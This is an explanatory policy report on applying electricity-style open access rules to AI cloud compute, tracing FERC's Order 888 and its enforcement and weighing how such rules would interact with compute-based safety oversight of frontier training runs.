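# Open Access Rules for AI Compute: Lessons from Electricity Transmission and Effects on Safety Oversight

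## What is an open access rule, and why would anyone apply it to AI compute?

If a company owns a facility that its rivals need, an open access rule legally requires it to serve them on the same terms as its own business. The best-known American example is Order 888, which makes electric utilities carry other companies' power over their lines. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, issued the order in 1996. Some legal scholars and advocacy groups now want similar duties for cloud providers, the companies that rent out compute. Compute here means the specialised chips, and the data centres and networks around them, that developers use to train and run AI models.

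Researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI want these same cloud providers to check who their customers are and to help governments see who is training the largest models. Each group has mostly written about its own part of the problem, although any law would apply to the same few firms.

### One owner, two businesses

An electric utility may own both power plants and transmission lines. If an independent company builds a cheaper plant nearby, it can reach buyers only over the utility's lines, because a second set would rarely pay for itself. The utility earns money by carrying the rival's power, but it may earn more by keeping that power off the market and selling its own.

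The utility can do this without refusing anyone access. Suppose the rival can generate a megawatt-hour for $30 and the utility for $35, and carrying either one costs $5. The rival should win the sale. But if the utility charges the rival $12 for carriage and counts only $5 against its own plants, the rival's delivered cost is $42 against the utility's $40, and the plant with the higher generating cost wins. The utility can also delay the rival's service or make it worse. These are all forms of self-preferencing, in which an owner favours its own or an affiliated business over rivals that depend on the same facility. FERC responded with Order 888, which, as Levine (2025) summarises it in *Rising energy demands and the threat to open access*, requires utilities to give every generator access to transmission and forbids them from favouring their own.

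AI developers can be in the same position as the independent generator. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips working together in one place, and many developers rent them because building a data centre costs so much up front. Their supplier is often also a competitor. Google, Microsoft and Amazon all rent out compute and sell their own models, such as Google's Gemini, and all three have invested in other developers.

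Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition authorities, examined those investments using confidential company documents. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) put the publicly reported investments at $13.75 billion from Microsoft in OpenAI, $8 billion from Amazon in Anthropic, and $2.55 billion from Google in Anthropic. The developers promised to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud. In return they got discounted compute, and Microsoft's deal included a supercomputer built exclusively for OpenAI. One cloud provider internally called its partnership a "bridge" until its own model could compete.

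FTC staff thought that cloud providers' partnerships with AI developers might make the providers more likely to limit compute for other developers, but they listed this as something to watch and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They found some discounts much larger than certain advertised ones, but did not establish how those compared with other private deals, so the discounts alone do not prove favouritism. Ramzanali (2025), in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, cites a more direct example from the same FTC study, in which one large provider pushed a startup down the queue for scarce chips to serve a big AI partner. This single anonymous case shows that the incentive can operate, but not how often it does.

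In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) explain why they doubt that competition law already deals with this problem. In a 2009 case, rival internet providers complained that AT&T charged them a high wholesale price for its lines while selling its own retail service cheaply, much like the utility in the example above. The US Supreme Court rejected the claim because AT&T had no duty to deal with them at wholesale, and so had no duty to treat them as it treated itself. Some lower courts have recognised an "essential facilities" doctrine, which can oblige a monopolist to share something that competitors cannot feasibly duplicate, but the Supreme Court has neither adopted nor rejected it. Lawsuits also come late and one at a time, and a startup may hesitate to sue the company that supplies its chips.

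In 2004 the Court explained its reluctance by observing that forced sharing may weaken the incentive to invest, both for the facility's owner and for a rival who might otherwise have built a second one. This objection is stronger for compute than for old transmission lines, because companies are still building most of the data centres in question.

### Four remedies that are easy to confuse

Writers use "open access", "neutrality" and "common carriage" loosely to refer to several different duties. An example helps distinguish these duties. A startup wants to rent 10,000 chips for three months from a cloud provider that also trains its own models.

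Under a **duty to serve**, the provider must serve the startup if the provider has capacity and the startup accepts the standard terms. Narechania and Sitaraman describe this as being "open to all comers". The duty is weak by itself because the provider can agree to serve the startup but set a price that nobody could pay.

**Non-discrimination** requires the provider to give similarly placed customers the same prices and quality of service, and its own model-building team counts as a customer. Historically, regulated companies had to publish their prices in documents called tariffs and stick to them. The rule still allows differences that have a legitimate reason. A customer who commits to three years may be cheaper to serve than one who wants three months, so charging the first a lower price is not necessarily unfair. US electricity law forbids only *undue* discrimination, and much of the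 argument in practice is about what counts as undue.

**Functional unbundling** lets the provider keep both businesses but makes it run and price the shared facility separately, so that its own researchers have to book chips on the same published terms as the startup. FERC chose this approach for electricity, letting one company keep owning both the plants and the wires as long as it treated them as separate operations. The weakness is that both operations still belong to a single firm, whose managers and shareholders still profit if the separation fails.

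**Structural separation** bans one company from owning both the shared facility and a business that competes for its use. Microsoft, for example, would have to sell either its cloud or its models. Narechania and Sitaraman consider this rule easier to enforce because a regulator only has to check what a company owns. The other remedies require the regulator to audit conduct or wait for complaints from customers who depend on the company they are accusing. Narechania and Sitaraman also point out that an independent provider, though it has no model of its own to favour, can still overcharge or discriminate among customers, so it may need to be subject to the first two duties as well. Separation also loses any benefits of joint ownership, and they would hold off on separating chip design from cloud services because they think integration there might bring such benefits.

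Rules like these have a long history in American law. Railways gave Standard Oil secret rebates of up to 50 percent (Nie, Skeadas and colleagues, *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, 2025) before Congress required them to publish their prices in 1887. In 1906, Congress also barred railways from hauling most goods in which they had a stake. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires telephone companies to connect their networks with those of competitors, so that a customer of a small carrier can still call everyone else.

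### Where compute sits in AI production

People in the industry describe AI production as a stack of layers, each depending on the one below. Chips are at the bottom, followed by the cloud, models, and applications. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) give the example of ChatGPT. When someone asks it a question, the application calls on one of OpenAI's GPT models, which runs in Microsoft's cloud on chips designed by Nvidia and made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

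One company can operate at several layers of the AI stack. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, runs a cloud, builds Gemini and puts AI into its search engine, according to *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026). Lawmakers could in principle impose an access duty at any of these layers. Narechania and Sitaraman consider one for chip makers while chips are scarce, and another for models.

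The cloud gets most of the attention because it looks the most like a utility. Nie and colleagues argue that search engines and social media are poor candidates for utility rules because they tailor what each user sees, whereas a provider can meter compute and sell it on uniform terms. This is only partly right. An hour on a given chip is a standard product, but a frontier training run, meaning the training of a model at or near the largest scale of its day, needs something much less standard, such as ten thousand chips wired together and available for the same three months.

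Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, reports estimates of cloud concentration for the third quarter of 2026 from Synergy Research Group, a market analysis firm.

| Provider | Share, Q3 2026 | Share, Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 26% | 29% |
| Microsoft | 19% | 20% |
| Google | 16% | 13% |
| Oracle | 4% | 3% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

The top three together hold 61 percent of a market that grew by 55 percent to $168 billion for the quarter. Their combined share barely changed from 62 percent a year earlier, although Amazon lost ground to Google. Among the newcomers, SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI earlier in 2026, has 3 percent, and Anthropic and the specialist provider CoreWeave have 2 percent each.

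These figures are limited evidence about AI compute because they cover business spending on all cloud infrastructure, including ordinary storage and web hosting, and exclude training that companies run on their own chips. A provider's share of the cloud market may therefore differ greatly from its share of the compute that can support a frontier training run. A market with three big sellers and others entering also differs from a single set of wires. The case for an access duty depends on whether compute is a bottleneck in the way transmission lines are, which remains an open question.

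### Compute as a place to watch from

The second reason for interest in cloud providers has nothing to do with prices. A government that worries about dangerous AI models would like to know about them early, preferably before anyone finishes training one. Data and algorithms are hard to keep track of because people can copy them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is different in four ways:

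- Outsiders can detect it, since a large run needs a large data centre and a great deal of power.
- Owners can exclude people from it, because chips are physical objects.
- It is easy to quantify.
- Only a handful of companies control key steps in making the chips.

At a minimum, oversight needs three facts about a frontier training run: who is behind it, where the chips are, and how large it is. The usual measure of size is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training. The sum is a short one:

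*training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × fraction of the peak achieved × seconds of use*

If the startup above ran its 10,000 chips for 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second each, it would use about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A regulator can compare that number with a training compute threshold, the level above which a law treats a model or training run as needing oversight.

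A cloud provider already has most of the data needed to estimate a customer's compute use. It knows how many chips it rented out and for how long, because it needs those figures for billing. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, think that billing records and basic technical data would probably let a provider tell training from other uses and estimate the compute consumed, without reading the customer's code or data. They propose that providers keep these records, verify customers' identities and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. The identity check is a know-your-customer (KYC) duty, which lawmakers would borrow from banking.

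Heim and colleagues accept that, without access to the customer's work, a provider cannot currently tell what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. If a developer splits a job between two providers, each sees only part of it. The method also provides little information about small, specialised models, some of which may be dangerous too.

The two proposals also cover different companies. Heim and colleagues want oversight to include companies that train on their own chips, since otherwise a developer could avoid it by calling its use internal. Ramzanali's access rules leave out fully private clouds, so a law that copied only his scope would miss some of the developers a safety regulator most needs to monitor.

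### The duty to serve and the duty to screen

Open access rules and safety oversight conflict most obviously over whom a provider must serve, since an access rule requires it to accept every customer and oversight requires it to screen customers and turn some away. Nie and colleagues object to Amazon's decision to drop the social network Parler after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, because they do not think private companies should make such choices alone. Heim and colleagues would rely on a provider's power to withhold compute, though for breaches of public rules. Screening also costs money, and Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge that it could raise barriers for the entrants an access rule is meant to help. Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition because their scheme applies only to customers whose workloads cost tens of millions of dollars or more. That threshold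 would probably exempt a university lab, but it might not exempt a startup trying to catch up with OpenAI.

Oversight through the cloud creates a subtler conflict over who sees customers' information. Ramzanali says large cloud providers can abuse their position by studying their customers' businesses and copying the successful ones. Under such oversight, these same providers would look more closely at what their customers are doing, including customers they compete with.

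Open access rules and safety rules both depend on published terms and good records. To catch undue discrimination, a regulator must know who asked for chips, what the provider offered them, at what price and how soon. To find frontier training runs, it must know who received chips, how many and for how long. Many of the same records would serve both purposes. An open access rule on compute would improve safety oversight overall only if its records helped more than its duty to serve got in the way.

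## How did US regulators open the transmission grid to competitors?

An early version of the 1935 Federal Power Act would have required every electric utility to carry power for anyone who made a reasonable request. Congress dropped that clause and let utilities decide whether to carry power for others, but it kept a ban on undue discrimination. Six decades later, FERC used that ban to impose much the same duty for wholesale power.

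Section 205 of the Act requires utilities to file their rates and terms with the regulator and forbids undue preference between customers. Section 206 lets the regulator replace a rate or practice it finds unduly discriminatory, either after a complaint or on its own initiative.

### From single cases to a general rule

Antitrust law forced some lines open before FERC did. Otter Tail Power Company supplied electricity to towns in Minnesota and the Dakotas. When several towns decided to run their own local systems, the company refused to sell them wholesale power or to "wheel" power to them, which means carrying electricity that someone else has sold. In *Otter Tail Power Co. v. United States* (1973), the Supreme Court held that these refusals broke the antitrust laws and that a court could order the company to wheel. The Court rejected Otter Tail's argument that such an order would conflict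 with the electricity regulator's powers, because Congress had never expressly given the regulator power to order wheeling.

The decision helped customers who could afford a lawsuit. It also gave utilities an argument they were still making in 2000, that a regulator could not order wheeling without express power to do so.

By then many more companies wanted access. In the mid-1990s, new gas-fired plants could generate power for roughly 3 to 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 9 to 15 cents for the nuclear plants that utilities had finished over the previous decade. These figures come from FERC's Order 888, *Promoting Wholesale Competition Through Open Access Non-Discriminatory Transmission Services by Public Utilities* (1996). An independent company could now undercut its local utility if it could reach the utility's customers.

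Congress responded with the Energy Policy Act of 1992, which let FERC order a utility to wheel power when a generator or another utility applied for it. A 1978 version of this power came with so many conditions that FERC issued only one order under it. By April 1996 FERC had acted on 14 applications under the new law and ordered wheeling in 12, but it still thought the procedure inadequate. A generator had to litigate each deal while the utility could use its own lines at once, and a buyer who needed power the next month could not wait for a ruling. The Edison Electric Institute, which represents investor-owned utilities, replied that disputes must be rare because customers had started only 19 such cases in three years. That number is weak evidence because a slow procedure also discourages people from using it.

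FERC had some leverage outside the 1992 Act. Utilities needed its approval to merge or to sell power at market prices, and in the late 1980s it began to make an open access tariff a condition of approval. These early tariffs covered only simple deliveries from one point to another, and they let the utility keep better service for itself.

In a 1994 case about American Electric Power, FERC changed its test for undue discrimination. It had previously mostly compared how a utility treated different outside customers, so a utility could pass by offering them all equally bad terms. Under the new **comparability standard**, a utility had to offer outsiders service on terms the same as or comparable to those it gave itself when using its own lines.

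Two years later, 106 of the roughly 166 utilities with interstate lines had filed some kind of open access tariff, but none met the standard that FERC was about to set. FERC called the result a "patchwork" of open and closed systems and decided to set one rule for all the utilities. Its staff forecast that the rule would save $3.8 to $5.4 billion a year.

### Who had to serve whom

Order 888, which FERC issued on April 24, 1996, applies to every "public utility" that owns, controls or operates interstate transmission lines. Under the Federal Power Act, that term covers mainly investor-owned companies and excludes most utilities owned by cities, customer cooperatives or the federal government.

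Each company had to file an open access tariff by July 9. FERC let the companies propose their own rates but wrote the other terms in a model tariff of about 135 pages, which it later posted online as the *Pro Forma Open Access Transmission Tariff* (2020). Within ten months, all 166 companies had filed the model tariff or asked for a waiver, according to the legal website FindLaw, and FERC had allowed only a few minor variations. Because the terms were nearly uniform, customers didn't have to learn a new set for each utility whose lines they used.

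Only "eligible customers" have a right to service, and FERC conceded in a footnote that access "is not open to all." Eligible customers include other utilities, federal agencies that sell power, anyone who generates electricity for resale, and power marketers, which trade electricity without necessarily owning plants or lines. A factory or household qualifies only if its state has opened retail sales to competition or its utility voluntarily offers the service.

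An eligible customer can choose between two kinds of service. With **point-to-point service**, the customer reserves megawatts between a named entry point and a named exit point. The utility holds capacity for a firm reservation, while a non-firm reservation gets whatever capacity is left over and may lose it at short notice. **Network service** suits a customer such as a town utility that buys from several plants and delivers to many places. The customer can use the whole grid to match its plants to its demand, as the owner does, and pays according to its share of the total load. A town that accounts for 5 percent of the load pays about 5 percent of the transmission system's annual cost.

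Before the open access rules, utilities had sometimes sold point-to-point service, but most had refused to sell network service, the flexible kind that they used themselves. Without network service, a rival with four plants and six delivery points might have to pay separately for many combinations of plant and delivery point.

### Functional unbundling and Order 889

FERC defined functional unbundling, its chosen remedy, by three requirements:

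- The utility must take transmission for its own new wholesale sales and purchases under the same tariff as everyone else.
- It must state separate rates for generation, transmission and the supporting services that keep the grid stable.
- It must get its information about the transmission system from the same electronic network as its customers.

Under Order 888, the utility in the earlier example, which charged its rival $12 for carriage and itself $5, would have to publish a single rate and charge it to its own wholesale business as well. FERC argued that this would give utilities a reason to propose fair terms, since the same terms would apply to them. But that incentive is weakened because a charge that a utility pays to itself stays within the company. The tariff requires the utility to record such payments in a separate account, where a regulator can see them, but keeping the rate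 fair still depends heavily on FERC's review of the rate itself.

Supporting services could have become another way to overcharge rivals. The order lists six of these "ancillary services". A customer must buy two of them, scheduling and the voltage control that generators supply, from the utility or the local grid operator. The other four cover moment-to-moment balancing, differences between scheduled and actual deliveries, and two kinds of backup generation. The utility must offer these four to anyone serving customers in its area, who may instead supply their own or buy them elsewhere. If the utility gives an affiliate a discount on any of the six, it must offer everyone the same discount at the same time and post it publicly.

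Many commenters told FERC that functional unbundling was too weak. Some independent generators and city utilities wanted utilities to sell either their plants or their lines. The FTC and the Justice Department suggested that utilities keep their lines but let an independent body operate them. They expected this to be easier to enforce than functional unbundling and cheaper than forced sales across the industry. FERC chose functional unbundling, the lightest option, because it had no evidence that this approach would fail. It promised to reconsider if the approach did fail, and later found that discrimination persisted.

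FERC did accept that functional unbundling would work only with a strong code of conduct, and it issued one the same day in a companion rule, Order 889. Without such a code, a control-room engineer who learned that a major line would shut for repairs could tell the company's sales team, who could then rearrange their deals before any competitor heard about it. The standards of conduct in Order 889 therefore separate the staff who run the transmission system from the staff who sell wholesale power, and define which contacts between them are allowed.

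Order 889 also created the information network, called the Open Access Same-Time Information System (OASIS). Each utility uses it to post its available transmission capacity, which it calculates by its own published method. Customers use it to request capacity and to advertise capacity they want to resell. The time stamp on a request sets the customer's place in the queue, which makes it harder for a utility to secretly move a favored customer ahead.

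### Full lines and the cost of expanding them

A duty to serve everyone on equal terms does not settle who goes first when capacity is short, so FERC's tariff sets priority by the length and firmness of the service.

Firm service of a year or more is first come, first served. To avoid a rush on the opening day, FERC treated all requests from the first 60 days as simultaneous and had an independent party rank them by lottery. For shorter firm service, a customer who asks for a longer term can displace one with a shorter term until a set deadline (one month ahead for monthly service, one day ahead for daily service), unless the existing holder matches the longer term. For non-firm service, longer requests also come first, and price breaks ties.

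The rules gave existing transmission customers an advantage. A customer with an expiring contract of at least a year can renew it ahead of newcomers if it matches the length of any competing request and pays the current rate. This protects a town that has relied on the same line for decades, but it may also keep the best routes with the customers who already have them.

The utility's own customers have no priority over long-term firm customers in reserving capacity. If an overload forces the utility to cut deliveries, it interrupts non-firm service first. Any cuts to firm service must fall proportionally on its own customers and on outsiders, as far as practicable. The utility has some room for abuse because the tariff gives it "sole discretion" to decide when an emergency justifies a cut.

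A utility's duty to serve continues even when its lines cannot carry a firm request. It must try to expand them, and the customer must pay the resulting costs to the extent that FERC's pricing policy allows. If running a different mix of power plants would free up a crowded line more cheaply, the utility must do that instead, and the customer pays the extra generating cost. A utility therefore cannot shut out a competitor just by building too little transmission, although the competitor may face a large bill and a long wait.

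### Reciprocity for utilities outside FERC's reach

City-owned, cooperative and federal utilities also own transmission lines, but FERC could not order them to file tariffs under sections 205 and 206. If these utilities could use the regulated companies' lines while keeping their own closed, they would have an unfair advantage over those companies.

FERC dealt with this through a condition of service. A customer that takes transmission from a utility under the tariff must offer that utility comparable service over any interstate lines the customer or its affiliates own. A city utility that brings in power across its neighbour's grid must let the neighbour use the city's lines in return. The condition still applies if the city buys the service through a power marketer. A customer that owns no lines must swear that it is not acting as a front for someone who does.

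This duty is narrower than the one on public utilities because the customer owes it only to the provider, or to fellow members if the customer belongs to a regional power pool. A non-public utility that wants to be certain of getting open access service can use a "safe harbor" by voluntarily submitting its own tariff to FERC for approval. If the terms match or improve on FERC's model tariff, public utilities must give it that service (FERC, 2020). The Energy Secretary also told the federal agencies that sell power to prepare tariffs following FERC's principles (Federal Register, 1997).

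### Paying for stranded costs

Utilities had built expensive plants, often with regulators' encouragement, because they expected to serve the same customers for decades. Once those customers could buy cheaper power elsewhere, the utilities might never recover what they had spent on the plants. The industry called the shortfall "stranded costs". If a departing customer did not pay its share, the remaining customers or the utility's shareholders would have to pay it.

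Order 888 lets a utility charge the departing customer. The formula compares what the utility would have earned with what it can now get for the same power:

*stranded cost = (expected annual revenue from the customer − annual market value of the power) × years the utility could reasonably have expected to keep serving*

Suppose a town has been paying a utility $10 million a year for power, excluding transmission. The utility can resell that power for $7 million a year, and it had good reason to expect the town to stay for another five years. If the town leaves, it owes the utility the $3 million difference for each of those five years, or $15 million.

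The town would save the same amount over five years by buying at the market price, so it comes out ahead during that time only if its new supplier charges less than the market value in the formula. South Carolina's state-owned utility objected to such charges for roughly this reason, arguing that customers who must pay to leave remain in the incumbent's power. However, for ordinary wholesale customers, the charge covers only contracts signed by July 11, 1994, and the utility must prove that it expected to keep serving the customer. The charge also applies only if the customer uses the old supplier's lines to reach the new one.

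The payment made open access easier for utilities to accept. *Order 888, Between the Lines* (1996), published that July in the trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly, described the apparent right to recover these costs as the most important part of the order for utility shareholders. The issue also dominated the requests from 137 parties for FERC to reconsider or clarify the order. Most utilities wanted a guarantee of full recovery, while many customers wanted to leave their contracts at once and pay nothing. In its reply, Order 888-A (1997), which has the same title as the original, FERC kept the charge for defined cases and let customers argue individually that their contracts should end early.

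The compromise let FERC answer the complaint that it was changing the rules after the utilities had spent the money. FERC had already learned from opening natural gas pipelines that it was better to settle such costs early.

### One request for 100 megawatts

Suppose an independent generator has found a buyer for 100 megawatts (MW) on the far side of a utility's grid and wants firm transmission service for five years. Under FERC's 1996 tariff, it must apply at least 60 days before the month service starts. The application gives the generator's identity, the grid entry and exit points, the locations of the plant and the final demand, the amount of capacity and the dates. The utility must keep the plant and demand locations confidential, except for reasons such as reliability or legal orders. The generator also pays a deposit equal to one month's charge.

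If an application is incomplete, the utility has 15 days to say so. It must try to fix small defects informally, but an application it sends back loses its place in the queue. If the application is complete and the lines have room, the utility must offer a contract within 30 days, and the generator has 15 days to sign.

Crowded lines make the process much longer. The utility first does a "system impact study" to find out how the extra 100 MW would affect the grid. If the grid needs new equipment, the utility then does a "facilities study" to work out what to build, what it will cost and how long it will take. The generator pays for both studies. The table shows the timetable if each side uses all the time it is allowed.

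| Step | Days | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Utility says that it needs an impact study and offers terms | 30 | 30 |
| Generator agrees to pay for the study | 15 | 45 |
| Utility completes the impact study | 60 | 105 |
| Utility offers terms for a facilities study | 30 | 135 |
| Generator agrees to pay for it | 15 | 150 |
| Utility completes the facilities study | 60 | 210 |
| Generator signs the contract and provides security for construction costs | 30 | 240 |

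So eight months can pass before construction begins. The generator faces strict deadlines and drops out of the queue if it misses one. The utility need only use "due diligence" to finish each study in 60 days, and can take longer if it explains why. But it must work as diligently on the generator's impact study as on its own studies, and hand over the working papers. A generator in a hurry can skip some of the steps after the impact study by agreeing to pay whatever the construction costs.

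Meanwhile, the utility must provide whatever capacity it can. If the existing lines can carry 60 of the 100 MW, the generator can use those 60 while it waits for the rest.

If the two sides cannot agree on a contract, the generator can tell the utility to file its proposed terms with FERC. Service then starts while FERC decides what is fair, if the generator provides the required security and promises to pay the final rate. The utility can no longer gain time by arguing over the price, which was much of what made the 1992 procedure so slow.

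The tariff gives the utility a limited set of reasons to turn the generator away:

- The generator is not an eligible customer or has not completed its application.
- It fails a credit check, or will not pay the deposit or its share of the upgrades.
- It has not arranged the transmission that it needs on neighbouring systems.
- It owns transmission lines and will not offer reciprocal service.
- The necessary upgrade would harm reliability or degrade existing firm service, or the utility has no right to build it.
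- Service would endanger the tax exemption on certain bonds that financed the lines, though the generator can get around this by applying under the 1992 procedure.

A project can also fail because the utility cannot complete the new lines. The utility's duty to serve then ends only if both sides agree that they have no reasonable alternative. If the generator disagrees, it can go to arbitration or to FERC. The utility may not refuse service on the ground that the generator will compete with it.

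Once service begins, the generator normally submits its hourly schedule by 10 a.m. on the previous day and can change it until 20 minutes before the hour. It can resell capacity it does not need to another eligible customer, subject to a price cap. It can also postpone the start for up to five years by paying one month's charge for each year of delay. But if another customer needs the capacity in the meantime, the generator must start paying the full rate or give up the capacity, which makes it expensive to hold unused capacity that others need. If the generator stops paying its bills, the utility needs FERC's approval to cut it off.

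### The court challenges

Utilities, states and customers sued over Orders 888 and 889. The D.C. Circuit heard the cases together in *Transmission Access Policy Study Group, et al. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2000) and upheld the orders on all but two points.

The main dispute was whether FERC could order open access at all. Opponents relied on *Otter Tail* and on the clause that Congress had dropped in 1935. FERC replied that although Congress had declined to impose a general duty, FERC could still impose a similar one as a remedy for discrimination. It had won this argument in a 1987 case about gas pipelines, when the same court allowed it to require open access under a nearly identical ban on discrimination. The court also warned against letting Congress's failure to grant a general power override its grant of a specific one.

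Opponents also attacked FERC's evidence. The Edison Electric Institute argued that FERC had not shown widespread wrongdoing, since it had collected only a few unproven allegations and more than 30 utilities had opened their lines voluntarily. FERC relied on the structure of the industry rather than on findings against each company. The companies that owned the lines also sold power, so they could profit by keeping rivals off the lines. The D.C. Circuit accepted this as a basis for an industry-wide rule. A regulator copying the approach would therefore not need to prove its case against one company at a time, provided it had the right statute.

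The court also upheld the reciprocity condition and the recovery of stranded costs, except for one technical detail of the recovery, which it sent back to FERC. It also told FERC to set a reasonable cap on the contract length that an existing customer must match to keep its place on a full line.

The states, which had traditionally regulated retail electricity, objected to FERC's claim of authority over "unbundled" retail transmission, which customers pay for separately from the power itself. In 1996 their regulators' national association asked FERC to give up that claim, according to *Order 888 Petitions Strong on Stranded Costs* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1996). FERC refused, and the dispute reached the Supreme Court as *New York v. FERC* (2002). New York argued that FERC should not regulate any retail transmission. The energy trader Enron argued that FERC's order should also have covered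 "bundled" retail sales, where a utility charges its own customers a single price for power and delivery.

The Court rejected both arguments. It ruled against New York, holding that the Federal Power Act gives FERC authority over interstate transmission whether the sale is wholesale or retail. It also held that FERC could reasonably leave bundled retail sales out of the order, because FERC had based the order on discrimination in the wholesale market. A utility could therefore keep supplying its own retail customers at a single price without buying the transmission for those sales under the tariff that its competitors had to use. Three justices dissented from the second holding because they thought FERC had not properly explained its choice.

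## How was the transmission rule enforced, and what did it achieve?

For most of Order 888's first decade, FERC enforced it by waiting for complaints. A customer who thought a utility had broken the tariff could file a formal case or call FERC's enforcement hotline. Both were slow compared with power trading, where a trader may have an hour to arrange transmission for a cheap block of electricity. If the utility wrongly refused to provide it, the seller found another buyer, and a later ruling could not restore the deal.

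Customers had other reasons not to complain. FERC's *Regional Transmission Organizations* (1999), usually called Order 2000, mentions the cost of bringing a case, sanctions too light to deter anyone, and fear of retaliation by a company whose lines the customer still needed. Duke, Florida Power and others still argued that having few formal complaints against them was a sign that the rule was working. That argument was as weak as the industry's earlier one about how few wheeling cases customers had started.

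### Postings, audits and fines

Outsiders could gather some evidence themselves from OASIS, the public network where utilities post their spare transmission capacity. In 1998 a group petitioning FERC for stricter rules cited OASIS records in which a utility had quickly confirmed its affiliate's requests for firm service while independent traders waited much longer. The records could not show whether the delays came from favouritism or from harder engineering questions, and FERC admitted that it often could not tell the two apart afterwards.

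FERC's auditors can examine internal trading records that no competitor sees. In *Whither Order No. 888?*, Moot (2005), an energy lawyer who had just become FERC's general counsel, reviewed what the audits had found by then. He listed errors in calculating spare capacity, lower-voltage lines missing from OASIS, and internal meetings that could have let sensitive information pass to the sales staff. He thought these faults mattered but fell well short of "rampant" discrimination.

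Until 2005, FERC could rarely fine anyone for breaking the tariff. It could order refunds and take back profits, but that is a poor deterrent when most violations go unnoticed. If FERC catches one violation in four and takes back only the profit on that one, the violator keeps the profit from the other three. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 let FERC impose penalties of up to $1 million for each day a violation continued.

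FERC first used this power in January 2007, when it approved settlements with five utilities for a total of $22.5 million, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Penalty Shot* (2007). By April 2008 it had approved 14 settlements with penalties of $300,000 to $10 million, for breaches of its gas rules as well as its electricity rules. FERC's *Revised Policy Statement on Enforcement* (2008) also reports that only about a quarter of completed investigations ended in a penalty, and staff closed more than half of companies' self-reports without action.

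### Favouritism in South Carolina, Idaho and Wisconsin

One of the five companies was SCANA, the owner of South Carolina Electric & Gas. Under the tariff, a utility may use network service to bring in power for its own customers. To buy power and resell it elsewhere, its traders must reserve and pay for point-to-point service, as a competitor would. SCANA's traders brought power in on network service, then sold it outside the system and paid for point-to-point service only to send it out. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2007) counts 1,109 such transactions between January 2002 and February 2006. The utility also left unused firm reservations out of the non-firm capacity it posted, which made its lines look fuller than they were.

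SCANA's lawyers had warned the head of trading in August 2004 that the practice might be an undue preference. A trader then read the tariff and concluded that it prohibited the practice. The head of trading told nobody outside the department and carried on for more than a year. The traders' bonuses depended partly on the margins they earned.

The practice ended after FERC published an audit of another utility, MidAmerican, in September 2005 and condemned the same use of network service. SCANA checked its own records, reported itself, dismissed the head of trading and disciplined three other employees. It paid a $9 million penalty and $400,000 in transmission charges, and gave up $1.4 million in profits, without admitting or denying a violation.

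FERC could impose the penalty only for the 49 transactions made after the 2005 Act took effect, so the penalty works out to about $184,000 per transaction. FERC considered the identifiable harm small and said it would have sought a considerably larger penalty if SCANA had not come forward.

Four years earlier, FERC had treated Idaho Power more leniently. The utility had let its trading affiliate benefit from the priority on the lines given to the utility's own customers, known as its "native load", and had transferred contracts to the affiliate without FERC's approval. IDACORP's *FERC Approves Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2003), a press release by the parent company, puts the refunds to trading partners at $321,518. The affiliate also had to transfer $5.8 million in benefits to the utility, most of which went towards lower customer bills. The settlement included new compliance and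 auditing programmes but no fine.

Idaho Power had also reported itself. Competitors were unlikely to discover either case, since they could not see which kind of service a trader had used for each sale. SCANA's lines were not congested, and the company found no sign that it had turned any customer away, so nobody had an obvious reason to complain.

Some complaints succeeded. After a complaint from Wisconsin Public Power, which supplies municipal utilities, FERC found in 1998 that Wisconsin Power & Light had unduly favored its own trading arm. By the end of 1999, FERC had issued formal orders raising serious concerns about how at least four utilities separated staff or shared information.

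### Why FERC lost faith in functional unbundling

FERC began its promised review of functional unbundling within three years, and customers sent it plenty of stories.

One complaint came from a group of utilities that depend on other companies' lines. American Electric Power (AEP) was responsible for reliability across its region and also sold power there. It cut a delivery to an Indiana municipal agency and told the agency seven minutes later, too late to arrange a replacement at the market price of $35 per megawatt-hour. The agency bought emergency power from AEP at $100. For the next few hours it paid AEP $35, despite having other offers at $17, because it could not risk another cut. The group conceded that AEP might have acted properly, but argued that a company that sells power should not decide whose deliveries to interrupt.

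The utilities answered that anecdotes from competitors proved nothing. They argued that many disputes came from honest mistakes under complicated new rules, from a shortage of lines, or from the priority that FERC itself had given to native load. Entergy added that developers were proposing 20,000 MW of new plants in its region, which it said they would be unlikely to do if they believed the grid was closed to them.

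FERC's conclusion was more cautious than later summaries suggest. It found that "opportunities for undue discrimination continue to exist" and that functional unbundling might not be an adequate remedy, but it expressly did not find that particular utilities were acting in bad faith. It mainly argued that Order 888 had left utilities' incentives unchanged, so FERC had to police conversations inside companies, which burdened both the agency and the utilities and would never catch every violation. It also worried that suspicion of favouritism alone would deter investors.

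There was also an engineering problem, which would have existed even if every utility had been fair. Electricity spreads over all available paths, so the lines in a region work as a single system. More than 100 owners were running parts of that system through 140 separate control areas, each with incomplete information about the others. Each owner also charged its own fee, so a long-distance sale might incur several fees. Southern Company told FERC that sending power 500 miles within its area cost $3 per megawatt-hour, while sending it the same distance from Boston to Washington cost about $14.

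### Regional grid operators and market monitors

Order 2000 encouraged utilities to hand control of their lines to a regional grid operator, an independent body that runs the lines of many owners. The owners keep the lines and earn a return on them, but they no longer decide who uses them. This arrangement goes further than functional unbundling, but it is not structural separation, because one company can still own both power plants and lines.

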